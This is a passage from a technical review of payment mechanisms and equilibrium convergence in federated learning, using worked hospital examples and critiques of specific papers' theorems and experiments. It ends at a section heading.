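Alkarmi and colleagues compare M^Shap with the Externality mechanism, M^E, which is their adaptation of Hurwicz's construction. In their model, client i's payoff depends on x_i, which is 1 plus the amount of data it can use, with every other client's samples weighted by how useful they are to client i:

a_i = 1 − x_i^(−b)

where b, between 0 and 1, sets how fast returns diminish. If a sample costs client i the amount c_i, its payment in an interior equilibrium is

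p_i = c_i·s_i − m_i·(x_i − 1)

where m_i is the client's marginal payoff from one more useful sample. The first term is the refund of the client's costs and the second is the charge for useful data. The client's utility therefore depends only on how much useful data it has, whoever collected it.

M^E maximises welfare at every equilibrium, but it doesn't directly reward contribution. Alkarmi and colleagues measure how well a mechanism rewards contribution by dividing each client's payoff plus payment by its Shapley value. The mechanism's reciprocity is the lowest such ratio over all clients and equilibria. M^Shap always has a reciprocity of 1, and no budget-balanced rule can do better, because giving one client more than its Shapley value leaves less for the others.

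They calculated the ratios under M^E for three clients and three sets of weights.

| Clients' data | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 | Reciprocity of M^E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally useful to all | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Unequally useful | 0.995 | 1.390 | 0.801 | 0.801 |
| Unequally useful, with one client's data harming another | 0.915 | 3.375 | 0.678 | 0.678 |

In the last row, client 3 gets about two thirds of its Shapley value while client 2 gets more than three times its own. When the clients are identical and contribute equally, the refund and the charge cancel under M^E, and payments are also zero under M^Shap.

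A ratio below 1 is not necessarily a problem, because the Shapley value ignores costs. If A collects all four samples, its Shapley value is 8 and B's is 0. At Lindahl prices, A receives 2 from B, so its payoff plus payment is 6 and its ratio is 0.75. But A and B each have a utility of 2, compared with 1 if each were alone. Alkarmi and colleagues defend M^E in a similar way, arguing that clients may accept an unequal division of the gain if they are already better off than they would be alone.

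### Who would leave

If all clients have the same payoff function, M^Shap leaves nobody worse off than training alone. A client can always collect the same amount of data as it would alone. The orders in which it arrives first then already give it the payoff it would have had alone, and the remaining orders can only add to this. Alkarmi and colleagues state the result for clients with equal costs, but the argument does not depend on that assumption. In the table of hospital examples, the hospital whose samples cost 2 ends up with 0.67 under M^Shap, compared with 0.5 alone.

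The guarantee breaks when data are more useful to some clients than to others. Suppose hospital B adds so much noise to the data it shares that they are no use to A, while A's data remain fully useful to B. Under M^Shap, A collects 3.90 samples and B collects 0.43. B has a payoff of 4.16, pays A 3.40 and spends 0.43 on its own samples, which leaves it 0.33, compared with 1 if it worked alone. B's samples help only B, and in half the orders they are added after A's, when they add little. B therefore pays A for nearly all of the model's value, even though it could have produced part of that value with its own samples.

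If B leaves and both train alone, welfare falls from 3.78 to 2. At Lindahl prices, B would pay A 2 for four samples and have a net benefit of 2, so it would stay.

Alkarmi and colleagues found similar failures when they varied the weights between three clients. Under M^Shap, two of the three could be worse off than alone, even when everyone's data helped everyone else. Under M^E, all three gained in every case. M^Shap can also leave a client worse off than alone when clients value the model differently. If B values the model three times as much as A does, M^Shap gives each hospital 7.66, but B could get 9 alone.

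### When a client's data harm the others

Alkarmi and colleagues prove that under M^E, a client does at least as well as it would alone if and only if its data help the others on balance. This holds for interior outcomes in which the client still has some useful data. A client whose data do net harm pays for that harm and would be better off leaving.

Under M^Shap, the threshold for joining instead depends on how the others' data affects the client. In a calculation with four clients, three of them valued each other's data fully and the effect of the fourth client's data ranged from harmful to useful. When the others' data slightly harmed the fourth client, M^Shap paid it enough to make joining worthwhile even if its own data mildly harmed them. When the others' data helped it, joining was worthwhile only if its data helped them by some minimum amount. When the others' data had no effect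 on it, the threshold was zero under both rules.

Alkarmi and colleagues count the departure of a harmful client as a point in favour of M^E. They are right about the client's data, but their model assumes that any data a client uses for itself also go into everyone else's model. A hospital with an unusual clinical protocol might benefit a great deal from the others' data, and the best arrangement could be to sell it the finished model and keep its data out, which neither mechanism allows.

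### Paying for every extra sample

The full-contribution mechanism of Doshi and colleagues, 2P-UPBReD, uses the tax-and-subsidy formula with numbers of samples in place of costs:

p_i = β · ( s_i − (1/(n − 1)) · Σ_{j≠i} s_j )

The rate β must exceed the highest marginal cost of any client plus an allowance for data that lower a client's own payoff. Each client's best choice is then to contribute fully, whatever the others do.

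The mechanism has two phases. In the first, the model stays at its starting weights while clients raise their contributions step by step until they reach their limits. In the second, they train the model together on all the data.

The rule is simple to run because the server doesn't need to know anyone's payoff and can set β from an upper limit on the cost per sample. But the sum of payoffs it is meant to maximise leaves out the clients' costs, on the grounds that the clients bear them, not the server.

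If the two identical hospitals can each contribute up to ten samples and the rate is 1.1, both contribute all ten, so the payments cancel.

| | Total samples | Sum of payoffs | Total cost | Payoffs minus costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payments | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Efficient | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 2P-UPBReD | 20 | 17.9 | 20 | −2.1 |

By Doshi and colleagues' measure, welfare has more than quadrupled. With costs included, it has fallen from 3 to about −2.1, and each hospital has a utility of −1.06. Neither can raise its utility while it stays in the scheme. If A cut its contribution to two samples, it would save 8 in costs but pay B 8.8 and have a worse model, and its utility would drop to −3.87. Each hospital would be better off leaving and training alone, so the equilibrium lasts only if both are required to take part.

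The rule works better when the hospitals have less data. With two samples each, full contribution is efficient. It gives higher welfare than free-riding as long as each hospital has fewer than 4.5 samples, and welfare stays positive up to eight. Many clients are in a similar position. A hospital that has already collected its scans for treatment can train on them at little extra cost, although labelling can still be expensive and the loss of privacy serious.

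Doshi and colleagues illustrate the need for payments with two clients that have five samples each, at costs of 0.04 and 0.02 per sample. They report that without payments only the cheaper client contributes, for a total payoff of 1.8, while full contribution gives 2. Subtracting the costs of 0.1 and 0.3 leaves 1.7 in both cases. The comparison is weaker still because the model in the unpaid case has not finished training. Further steps would bring it to the best possible weights, where the example's formula gives the model the same value however little data the clients supply, so the 0.3 spent on full contribution would be wasted.

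### The case for more data than the clients want

Maximising data makes more sense if people outside the federation also benefit. In the self-driving example of Karimireddy and colleagues, better models may prevent accidents and save lives, but the people who avoid an accident are not clients, so their gains aren't counted in any client's payoff. Data that one developer collects this year can also train other developers' models later. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that giving everyone free access to existing data is best in the short term, but that maximising the amount of new data probably does more for society in the long run.

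Their own mechanism uses what they call accuracy shaping instead of money. The server gives each client a model whose accuracy depends on how much data the client supplied. To lower the accuracy, it can train a model on only part of the data or add noise to the full model. Each client must get at least the accuracy it could reach with its own samples, so nobody loses by joining.

With the two identical hospitals, such a scheme could give a hospital that collects up to one sample only the model that its own data would produce. Beyond that, each extra sample would raise the value of the model it receives by slightly more than the sample's cost, until it has the full model trained on everybody's data. Each hospital then collects up to 5.83 samples, for a total of 11.66. Both get the full model, which gives each a payoff of 6.83 and a utility of about 1, the same as it would have had alone. Welfare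 is therefore about 2, and the whole gain from cooperation has gone into extra data.

This is the most that the hospitals would supply willingly without outside money if they share the work equally, well short of the 20 samples that 2P-UPBReD extracts. The server has to know each client's cost to draw these curves. Karimireddy and colleagues show how to design curves that lead clients to reveal their costs when the server doesn't know them, though this leaves the server somewhat worse off. The scheme also assumes that clients send their data to the server. With federated averaging, the server would have to send out weaker versions of the model throughout training.

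A large enough benefit to outsiders could justify 20 samples from the hospitals. Suppose patients elsewhere gain v√S from the model. For 20 samples to be better than free-riding, v has to be at least 1.47, about three quarters of what one hospital gains. For 20 to be the best total, v has to be 4.94, so outsiders would have to gain more than both hospitals together. Gains that large are plausible for road safety, but less so for a model that helps one consortium schedule its operating theatres.

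Even then, the hospitals don't have to bear the loss. Suppose they split their costs equally through the taxes and subsidies described earlier, and a government adds 0.55 per sample. Both hospitals would then want 20 samples in total. Each would have a utility of 4.47 instead of −1.06, and the government would pay about 11, half of what the outsiders gain.

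## When do best-response and gradient updates reach a Nash equilibrium?

The comparisons of payment rules so far assume the hospitals start at a Nash equilibrium. Real hospitals would start somewhere else, know little about each other's payoffs and adjust their contributions over time. They can reach an equilibrium only if one exists and their adjustments lead to it.

### Existence

Equilibria exist under fairly mild conditions. In 1965 J. Ben Rosen proved that a game has a Nash equilibrium if each player chooses from a bounded range, utilities vary continuously with everyone's choices, and each player's utility is concave in its own choice. Murhekar and colleagues apply this to federated learning, assuming that payoffs are concave in a client's own contribution and that costs are convex, so each further sample costs at least as much as the one before.

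The proof maps each list of contributions to the clients' best responses to it. An equilibrium is a list that is among its own best responses. When utilities are concave, each client's best responses form an interval, and Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that an equilibrium exists.

Without concavity, a best response can jump. Murhekar and colleagues construct a game with three clients in a circle, where each can contribute any amount from 0 to 1 at a cost of 0.25 per unit. A client's payoff is 1 if either it or the client before it contributes slightly more than a half. The payoff is 0 if both contribute clearly less than that, and it rises steeply between the two levels.

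A client does best to contribute nothing if the client before it contributes enough, and otherwise to spend about 0.125 on a contribution just over a half. Each client therefore wants to do the opposite of its predecessor, which three clients in a circle cannot all do at once, although four could by alternating. The three clients in Procaccia and colleagues' example form a similar circle but can only supply whole samples. Here contributions vary smoothly, so it is the sudden rise in payoff that rules out an equilibrium.

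Whether an equilibrium exists also depends on what clients want. *One for One, or All for All* (Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2021) studies clients that each need to reach a target accuracy while contributing as few samples as possible. In a stable equilibrium, no client can cut its contribution and still meet its target. The paper proves that one exists if a client's own samples always improve its accuracy at some minimum rate, and other clients' samples improve it no faster than some maximum rate. A small change by one client then needs only a small adjustment by another.

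They also give an example where clients contribute whole samples and no equilibrium exists. Three clients again form a circle. Each has a single data point that can be in one of two positions, and the position of one client's point determines the label of the next client's. Training on one client's sample gives the model the right answer for that client and the next one in the circle, so each client again wants to contribute only if its predecessor doesn't.

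Even where a stable equilibrium exists, it can be wasteful. Suppose one client's data overlap with everybody else's, while the other clients' data overlap only with that client's. Everyone's targets could be met with the fewest samples if the central client did the sampling. But the central client meets its own target as soon as anyone else samples, so in equilibrium it does little and the others each collect their own samples. Blum and colleagues prove that with k clients, even the best equilibrium can need about √k times as many samples as necessary, which is roughly ten times as many with 100 clients.

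They find a more favourable case when accuracy is linear in the contributions, any two clients' data are equally useful to each other, and all clients have the same target. If everyone contributes something in the best equilibrium, it uses as few samples as possible, so any waste comes from clients that drop out. The hospitals' payoffs instead keep rising with more data, and even if both contribute, they stop at one sample in total when four would be best.

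### Jumping to the best response

In best-response dynamics, each client repeatedly switches to its best contribution given what the others currently contribute. Without payments, each hospital wants a total of one sample, so its best response is to make up any shortfall left by the other. If both start at zero and update simultaneously, each collects one sample. Each then drops back to zero because the other's sample is enough, and the cycle repeats.

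| Starting contributions of A and B | Both move at once | A moves, then B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 and 1, then 0 and 0, for ever | 1 and 0, settled |
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.7 and 0.7, then 0.3 and 0.3, for ever | 0.7 and 0.3, settled |
| 2 and 2 | 0 and 0, then 1 and 1, for ever | 0 and 2, then 0 and 1, settled |

Taking turns leads to an equilibrium because each hospital responds to the other's current contribution. But the order affects how much data each one supplies. If there is too little data, the first hospital to move supplies all of the shortfall. If there is too much, the first to move drops out and leaves the other to supply the data. If neither has contributed anything yet, each would prefer the other to go first.

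A proof that an equilibrium exists does not rule out such cycles, though papers sometimes treat it as if it did. *DisC* (2026), a scheme for clients that choose how much to participate in training over a wireless network, uses a fixed-point theorem to prove that its game has an equilibrium, then presents this as a guarantee that the clients "can converge" to one. The hospitals' game has infinitely many equilibria, but two hospitals that start from nothing and keep updating at the same time never reach any of them.

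### Small steps

A client such as a hospital can find its best response only if it knows what the model would be worth at total sample counts that nobody has tried. Gradient play requires less information. Each client estimates how much one more sample would change its utility, then takes a small step in the direction that raises its utility. Murhekar et al. and Doshi et al. both call this best-response dynamics, although a small step may end far from the best response.

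With n identical hospitals, no payments and a step size of δ, each hospital changes its contribution in every round by

δ · (1/√S − 1)

Near the equilibrium total of one sample, the term in brackets is about half the remaining gap. All n hospitals correct for the same gap, so together they close a share nδ/2 of it per round. If that share is above 1 they overshoot, and if it is above 2 they end up further away than before. A total that starts near the equilibrium therefore converges to it only if δ is below 4/n, which is 2 for two hospitals and 0.4 for ten. Ten hospitals that start with equal contributions and use a step of 0.45 end up alternating between totals of 0.65 and 1.73 samples indefinitely.

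Each hospital's step is reasonable on its own, but the group overreacts. A suitable step therefore depends on how many others are adjusting.

### Payments make the approach slower

Balanced payments with β = 1 − 1/n make identical clients choose the efficient total. They also reduce a hospital's cost of collecting a sample to 1/n. The change per round becomes δ · (1/√S − 1/n), and the total settles at n² samples. Near that point, the hospitals close only a fraction δ/(2n²) of the remaining gap each round. For the same small step size, this is n³ times slower than without payments.

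| Share of the gap closed per round, with δ = 0.1 | Without payments | With payments |
|---|---|---|
| Two hospitals | 10% | 1.25% |
| Ten hospitals | 50% | 0.05% |

Convergence is slow because accuracy has almost stopped rising at the efficient total number of samples. A few samples more or fewer hardly change the value of the next one, so the hospitals have little incentive to adjust.

For the same reason, a small gap reduces welfare only slightly. With a step of 0.1, ten hospitals need roughly 2,000 rounds of updates to get from one sample to 81. Welfare is then 99, compared with a maximum of 100, so it hardly matters how long the last 19 samples take. The 2,000 rounds are a bigger problem, because in the protocol of Murhekar and colleagues, clients update their contributions once after each fresh training run, and each run takes 50 rounds of communication. But clients compute their steps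 from an estimated accuracy curve that the server gives them, so they could work out the whole sequence in advance and train once at the end.

A larger step doesn't solve the problem, because a step that works well near the end is far too large at the beginning. Near 100 samples, a step of 200 would close the gap almost at once. From a total of one sample, the same step would make each hospital collect 180 more, for a total of 1,801. The hospitals could reduce their contributions in later updates, but they couldn't recover the money already spent on collecting data.

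### The convergence theorem

Murhekar and colleagues prove that gradient play converges under two conditions. Both concern a matrix G with one row and one column per client. The entry in row i and column j is the change in client i's gain from one more sample when client j adds a sample:

G_ij = ∂²u_i / ∂s_j ∂s_i

The first condition, which they call strong concavity, is that G + λI is negative semi-definite for some λ above zero, where I is the identity matrix. In other words, if v is any list of changes in contributions, vᵀGv must be at most −λ times the squared length of v. The second condition is that no entry of G exceeds L in size. If the step size is δ = λ/(n²L²), their Theorem 3.2 guarantees that the gradient g, the list of everybody's gains from one more sample, is shorter than ε after

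T = (2n²L²/λ²) · log(‖g₀‖/ε)

rounds, where ‖g₀‖ is its length at the start. (Clients that have reached a limit and would like to go beyond it count as having a gain of zero.)

The proof follows the length of the gradient. One step changes g into approximately g + δGg, whose squared length is

‖g‖² + δ²‖Gg‖² + 2δ·gᵀGg

The middle term is at most δ²n²L²‖g‖² by the second condition, and the last term is at most −2δλ‖g‖² by the first. With the chosen step size, the three terms sum to at most (1 − λ²/(n²L²))‖g‖², so the gradient shrinks by at least a fixed proportion every round.

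The bound can be very loose. Suppose ten identical hospitals each have a cost of s + 0.05s² for s samples, so each extra sample costs slightly more than the last. Then λ is 0.1, and L is 1 as long as the total stays above about 0.7 samples. The theorem requires a step of 0.001 and guarantees a hundredfold reduction in the gradient only after 92,000 rounds. The second condition also fails if the hospitals start at zero, where the slope of 2√S is infinite. From a total of 0.01 samples, one update with a step of 0.1 would make each hospital collect almost a whole sample.

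### Why the theorem does not cover the hospitals

Murhekar and colleagues write that Theorem 3.2 applies to payoffs that depend only on the total amount of data, and that it ensures fast convergence to the welfare-maximising equilibrium under their payments. Both claims are false if costs are linear and a unit of money is always worth the same.

In that case, client i's gain from one more sample changes only because the total changes, and it makes no difference who adds the sample. Every entry in row i of G is therefore the same number, the second derivative of client i's payoff. Such a matrix has rank one. For two hospitals at a total of one sample, it is

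G = [ −0.5  −0.5 ; −0.5  −0.5 ]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Now suppose A collects one more sample and B one fewer, so v = (1, −1). The total is the same, so nobody's gain changes and Gv is zero. But the first condition requires vᵀGv to be at most −2λ, which is below zero. No λ above zero satisfies this. The same is true for any number of clients, because a rank-one matrix always leaves some such direction in which nothing changes. The balanced payments are linear in contributions too, so they add nothing to G.

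This is the case that their welfare theorem was meant to cover, since it requires linear costs and payoffs that depend only on the total. (The first condition can hold if money matters more to clients that have less of it and β is below 1 − 1/n.)

If each further sample costs a client more than the last, uneven splits cost more than even ones, so the clients have a reason to even them out. With identical payoffs, rising marginal costs and payments at β = 1 − 1/n, the equilibrium is efficient and gradient play satisfies the first condition. But the payments refund most of the rise in marginal cost, which divides λ by n and multiplies the bound on the number of rounds by at least n².

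Even without the theorem, the total number of samples converges for identical hospitals with linear costs if the step size is small enough. The final split depends on where the hospitals start. Both gain the same amount from one more sample, so each update changes their sample counts equally and preserves the initial difference, unless one of them reaches zero. Under the payments, hospitals that start with 3 and 0 samples finish with 3.5 and 0.5. The uneven split does no harm, because the payments give both hospitals the same utility however they divide the work.

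Without payments, the outcome depends on the starting point. If A starts with 0.6 samples and B with none, they finish with 0.8 and 0.2, and utilities of 1.2 and 1.8. If both start from zero, each gets a utility of 1.5. B can do better still by refusing to adjust, since A would then collect the whole sample and B's utility would be 2. So following gradient play isn't necessarily in a client's interest, even when it leads to an equilibrium.

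### Passing through the best outcome

When clients value the model differently, gradient play can lead away from the best outcome. For the clients with payoffs of 2√S and 4√S, a cost of 1 per sample and payments that split all costs equally, welfare is highest, at 9, with nine samples. Even if each client starts with 4.5 samples, gradient play eventually leads them away from this total.

When the total is nine samples, one more is worth 1/3 to client 1 and 2/3 to client 2, and costs either of them 1/2 after the payments. Client 1 therefore reduces its contribution and client 2 raises its own by the same amount, so the total stays at nine. With a step size of 0.1, this continues for 270 rounds, until client 1 contributes nothing. Client 2 then keeps adding data until the total is 16, and welfare falls from 9 to 8.

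If the clients had stopped after 200 rounds, they would have had the maximum welfare without being at an equilibrium. At convergence, their welfare is a ninth lower. Judging success only by whether contributions have settled would therefore mean counting the converged outcome as the success.

### Potential games

Convergence is much easier in some games, such as potential games. When one player in a potential game changes its strategy to raise its own utility, a single function, called the potential, rises by the same amount. Any combination of strategies that maximises the potential is therefore an equilibrium, because a player that could still gain would raise the potential further.

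If all clients have the same payoff a(S), federated learning is a potential game, with potential

P = a(S) − (the clients' total cost)

When one client changes its contribution, the payoff part of the potential changes by as much as that client's payoff, and the cost part by as much as its cost. An equilibrium exists here even without concavity. With a minimum viable dataset, below which the model is worthless, some combination of contributions still maximises the potential and is therefore an equilibrium. The example with three clients in a circle has no equilibrium because each client relies on a different neighbour, so the clients do not share a payoff.

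For two hospitals without payments, the potential is 2√S − S, which peaks at one sample, while social welfare is 4√S − S, which peaks at four. The peaks differ because welfare counts the shared payoff once for each hospital, while the potential counts it only once. When a hospital improves its own payoff, it also raises the potential, so the hospitals end up with too little data. With the payments that split costs equally, the potential is 2√S − S/2, exactly half of social welfare, so the same updates maximise welfare.

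The payments based on the Shapley value also produce a potential game. In 1989 Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell showed how to assign a number to any group of participants so that each one's Shapley value is the amount by which the number falls if that participant leaves. For two hospitals, A and B, the number is half the total of what A's data, B's data and their combined data are each worth to everyone. The number for the group without A does not depend on how much A contributes, so when A changes its contribution, its Shapley value changes by the same amount as the whole group's number. Subtracting everyone's costs from the whole group's number gives the game's potential.

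| Two identical hospitals | No payments | Costs split equally | Shapley payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential | 2√S − S | 2√S − S/2 | 2(√s_A + √s_B + √S) − S |
| Total at its peak | 1 | 4 | 5.83 |
| Split at its peak | Any | Any | 2.91 each |
| Social welfare | 3 | 4 | 3.83 |

Under the Shapley payments, the potential has a single peak, which fixes both the total and the split. The first condition of Theorem 3.2 also holds, because a hospital's own data lose value to it faster than the other hospital's data do. The dynamics are therefore better behaved than under an equal split of costs, but the outcome is slightly worse.

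### When taking turns converges

Liu, Wang and Zuazua (2024), in *Nonlinear Equilibrium Transitions in a Potential Game Model for Federated Learning*, prove that if players in a potential game take turns making best responses, any point their choices settle at or keep returning to is an equilibrium. Within the first K turns per player, they also reach a point where no player could gain more than an amount proportional to 1/K by changing its own choice. Both results assume that each player chooses from a bounded range, and that its utility curves downwards in its own choice by at least some minimum amount, with a slope that never changes abruptly.

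Each best response raises the potential by at least a fixed multiple of the squared size of the move. The potential has a maximum, so the moves eventually become small. Unlike Theorem 3.2, this argument only needs each utility to curve in the client's own contribution. The identical hospitals meet this condition whenever the total contribution is above zero, although their matrix G has rank one.

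In Liu and colleagues' own game, the server pays clients for effort, measured in passes through their data per round. The pay per unit of effort is the average effort times λ, which here is a reward factor that the server sets. In a variant with unequal datasets, clients with more data count for more in the average. Each client's cost grows with the square of its effort. When one client works harder, the rate of pay rises for everyone, which encourages the others to work harder too, whereas the hospitals cut back when others contribute.

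Equilibrium effort can jump suddenly when the reward factor crosses a critical value. Suppose two clients can each choose any effort from 1 to 5, and each client's cost is the square of its effort. The critical reward factor is 4/3. Below it, the only equilibrium is for both to make the minimum effort, and above it both make the maximum. At exactly 4/3, any equal pair of efforts is an equilibrium. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues of 1,000 clients whose costs differed, raising the factor from 2.90 to 2.91 increased average equilibrium effort from 1.32 to 16.41 passes.

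Best responses converge more slowly near the jump. If two clients start at an effort of 5 and the factor is 1.3, each response is 7% lower than the effort it responds to, and both clients reach the minimum after about 22 responses. If the factor is 1.33, this takes more than 200. A server operator who watched only the first few rounds might conclude that the higher effort was stable.

The server's choice of λ determines which equilibrium the clients reach. The game has no term for the value of the trained model, so its equilibria can't show whether 16 passes per round are better for everyone than one once costs are included. Liu and colleagues describe the game as a simplified model of incentives and measure the effect on accuracy separately.

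### Adjusting contributions while the model trains

In practice, the value of a sample depends on how far training has progressed, so the payoff curve is not fixed, as assumed so far. Doshi and colleagues update the model and the contributions together in UPBReD, the basic version of their mechanism, which has no payments. In each round, every client takes one gradient step on its contribution using the current model, and computes how the model's weights should change to raise its own payoff. The server averages these weight changes, updates the model and sends every client the new weights and contributions.

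They prove that contributions and weights converge together under three conditions. G must satisfy the same condition as in Theorem 3.2, and the average payoff must curve downwards in every direction in which the weights can change. The contributions must also pull towards their equilibrium more strongly than a change in them shifts the direction of training, and the weights must pull towards theirs more strongly than a change in them shifts the contributions. The combined length of the two gradients then shrinks by a constant factor each round.

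The permitted step sizes shrink with the square of the number of clients and, for the weights, with the square of the number of weights. Doshi and colleagues use models with millions of weights in their experiments, but they report that small constant steps work well in practice and regard the requirement as an artefact of the proof.

The condition on G is a more serious obstacle, because it fails again whenever payoffs depend on contributions only through the total and costs are linear. This includes the paper's own example, in which each of two clients has the payoff

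1 − ((1 − w₁)² + (2 − w₂)²)/(s₁ + s₂)

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights. Doshi and colleagues report that the algorithm converges to weights of 0.5 and 1.5, with client 2 supplying all the data. At that point client 2 has no reason to change its contribution, but both weights are still improving. The next step takes them to 0.55 and 1.55. Further data are then worth less than they cost client 2, which starts to cut its contribution.

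Their definition of equilibrium also differs from the usual one: no client can gain by changing its contribution while the weights stay fixed. This ignores the main effect of contributing less, which is a worse finished model. Such an equilibrium shows that clients have stopped adjusting during training, but they might choose differently if they compared the finished models.

*Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation* also combines the two processes. Clients adjust the size of their datasets in every round of federated averaging, and the paper gives explicit bounds on the number of rounds needed to approach both a good model and an equilibrium, including for the non-convex losses of neural networks. These bounds require the game to be strongly monotone, which is essentially the first condition of Theorem 3.2, so they do not cover hospitals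 with linear costs either.

A further question in the paper is whether clients could reach the best of several equilibria without payments. This question arises only in games that are not strongly monotone, since a strongly monotone game has only one equilibrium. In the hospital example, choosing among equilibria would determine who collects the one sample, but would not bring the total any closer to four.

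### Clients with conflicting aims

Competing clients may not want a common model. Yoon, Choudhury and Loizou (2025), in *Multiplayer Federated Learning*, consider clients that each train their own model, or choose their own action, and whose results depend on one another's choices. In their algorithm, PEARL-SGD, each client takes several gradient steps on its own choice while treating the others' last known choices as fixed. The server then collects all the choices and sends the full list to every client.

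They prove that this converges if every client's loss is convex in its own choice, the gradients satisfy a smoothness condition, and the combined gradient always pulls towards the equilibrium with a strength proportional to the distance. The hospitals' game without payments does not meet the last condition. It has many equilibria, and the gradient is zero at all of them, so it cannot move the hospitals from one to another.

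The step size must shrink roughly in proportion to the number of steps between messages. Otherwise each client runs all the way to its best response to out-of-date information, which Yoon and colleagues call player drift. They give an example with two clients and opposed interests, in which one chooses u to minimise, and the other chooses v to maximise, the quantity

(μ/2)u² + uv − (μ/2)v²

The equilibrium is at u = v = 0, and the clients' best responses to each other are u = −v/μ and v = u/μ. With μ = 0.5, simultaneous best responses double the distance from the equilibrium every round. If the clients take turns, their choices quadruple in size each time both have moved. But simultaneous gradient steps converge if the step size is below 0.8.

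This is almost the reverse of the hospitals' case, where play reaches an equilibrium as soon as one hospital makes a best response, but the usual theorems about gradient play do not apply. The hospitals share a payoff, unlike the two opponents. An update rule that works in one federation may therefore fail in another whose members want different things from the model.

Letting clients train for longer between messages reduces communication only when the gradients are noisy, as they are when clients use small random batches. Yoon and colleagues prove that the number of messages can then grow with the square root of the number of training steps. Without noise, the smaller step sizes needed for longer training between messages cancel the reduction. The paper's tests on games with quadratic losses showed the same pattern.

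Each message from the server contains every client's choice, so it grows with the number of clients. This growth is a heavy burden if the choices are neural networks, which is why Yoon and colleagues recommend the method for small groups of organisations. It hardly matters if each choice is only a number of samples. A follow-up, *Compressed Per-Player Local Methods for Multiplayer Federated Learning* (2026), reduces communication by compressing what clients send.

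### No rule works for every game

Gradient play and best-response dynamics are both uncoupled, meaning that each player's adjustments depend on its own payoffs and on what the others do, but not on the others' payoffs. Hospitals have little choice but to adjust this way, since they don't know what the model is worth to each other. In 2003 Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no uncoupled rule that moves players smoothly from their current choices leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game. Such rules can fail even in small games with a single equilibrium.

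They later got round this by using randomness and a short memory. Players keep their choices if nobody wants to change, and otherwise try new ones at random. If the game has an equilibrium in which no player randomises, the players will eventually find it. But the method is little better than blind search, and the time it takes can grow exponentially with the number of players.

Sharing payoffs would not remove the difficulty either. In 2023 Jason Milionis, Christos Papadimitriou and two co-authors proved that for some games, no rule that turns the players' current choices into their next ones leads to a Nash equilibrium from every starting point, even if the rule uses everyone's payoffs. Those games are unusual in that small changes to the payoffs would alter the set of equilibria. But the co-authors also showed that if the rule only has to reach an approximate equilibrium, and the approximation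 has to be close enough, a game picked at random has some chance, however small, of being one where every such rule fails.

These results concern games in general, and a federation may have a structure that avoids them. Identical payoffs make it a potential game, and rising marginal costs can make gradient play converge. Tang and Wong's algorithm for agreeing on a number of training rounds converges because the organisations' messages jointly solve one concave problem. Three clients that rely on each other's data in a circle have no such structure, and if their game has no equilibrium, no rule for adjusting contributions can reach one.

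## Do these schemes reach high-welfare equilibria in experiments?

Four research groups have tested payment schemes with actual model training, so that clients' payoffs come from a trained model. Most auction simulations, and those of Tang and Wong, instead calculated payoffs from formulas or fitted curves. In the four groups' experiments, payments usually raised welfare, but often not by much, and in many cases it is unclear whether the clients had reached an equilibrium when the runs ended.

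### A 2% gain on handwritten digits

Murhekar and colleagues built their taxes and subsidies into a training procedure called FedBR-BG. On MNIST they used ten clients, each with 100 training images and ten test images from the same source. A client's payoff is the share of its test images that the model classifies correctly, and 0.005 is deducted for each image it contributes. The clients start with random contributions, train a model for 50 rounds of federated averaging, adjust their contributions and start again with a new model. They do this 100 times, which takes 5,000 rounds of communication.

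Because all costs are equal, the rate β is 0.9, and each image costs its contributor 0.0005 after the subsidy. A client therefore adds images as long as ten more would raise accuracy by at least half a percentage point. In FedBR, the version without payments, ten more images would have to raise accuracy by five points. The comparison also includes ordinary federated averaging, in which every client contributes all its data, and MWFed, a variant of it that Blum and colleagues proposed.

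| Total welfare | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 4.909 | 4.582 |
| MWFed | 5.230 | 4.891 |
| FedBR, no payments | 5.340 | 5.681 |
| FedBR-BG, with payments | 5.459 | 5.891 |

Payments raised welfare by 2.2% on MNIST and 3.7% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The gain over federated averaging is larger, mainly because that method makes every client spend 0.5 on data, half the highest possible payoff.

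The lead over FedBR on MNIST is only 0.119 for all ten clients together, and a single client gains 0.1 by classifying one more of its ten test images correctly. Murhekar and colleagues report no error bars, so chance could explain a lead this small.

They also don't report the highest possible welfare or how much data the clients contributed, but the scores limit what both could have been. Under FedBR-BG on MNIST, the average utility is 0.546, which equals the model's accuracy minus 0.0005 for each image the clients contributed in total. If they contributed 300 images, accuracy was 69.6%, and if they contributed 900, it was 99.6%. Small networks commonly reach about 90% on MNIST after training on a few hundred images. With 300 images and 90% accuracy, the average utility would be 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75, far above 0.546. So either the model was unusually poor for its data, or the clients contributed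 much more data than was efficient.

### One result in five columns

Murhekar and colleagues also give scores for p = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and FedBR-BG scores highest each time. The scores reach 54,589 at p = 0.2 because the formula leaves out the 1/n. Dividing by n^(1/p), with n = 10, gives 0.546 for all five of FedBR-BG's MNIST scores, so the five columns amount to one result.

If the p-means are equal, all clients had the same utility. Payments could produce this because they split the cost equally, provided that the model is equally accurate for everyone. Equal utilities are harder to explain for FedBR, which has no payments and whose five scores all become 0.534. Under FedBR, a client that contributes ten more images than another has a utility 0.05 lower, and initial differences in contributions should persist because the update rule changes everyone's contribution by the same amount.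 The simplest explanation is that the scores for lower p are one average multiplied by n^(1/p), in which case they give no information about the worst-off clients.

The CIFAR-10 scores have a different problem, which is that they fit about ten clients, although Murhekar and colleagues state that they used 100. At p = 0.2, leaving out the 1/n multiplies the score by 100,000 for ten clients and by ten billion for 100. The reported score of 60,385 therefore gives a plausible 0.604 for ten clients and almost zero for 100. But with ten clients, federated averaging would have reached 95.8% accuracy from 1,000 photographs, which is more than networks of the type they used normally reach with all 50,000 training photographs. With 100 clients, its accuracy would have been a more believable 54.6%.

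For ten clients, the FedBR-BG scores on CIFAR-10 are 0.604, 0.579, 0.602, 0.561 and 0.589 as p rises from 0.2 to 1. The p-mean of a fixed set of utilities never falls as p rises, so these scores can't all come from the same set. They might come from separate training runs.

### Measuring half a percentage point

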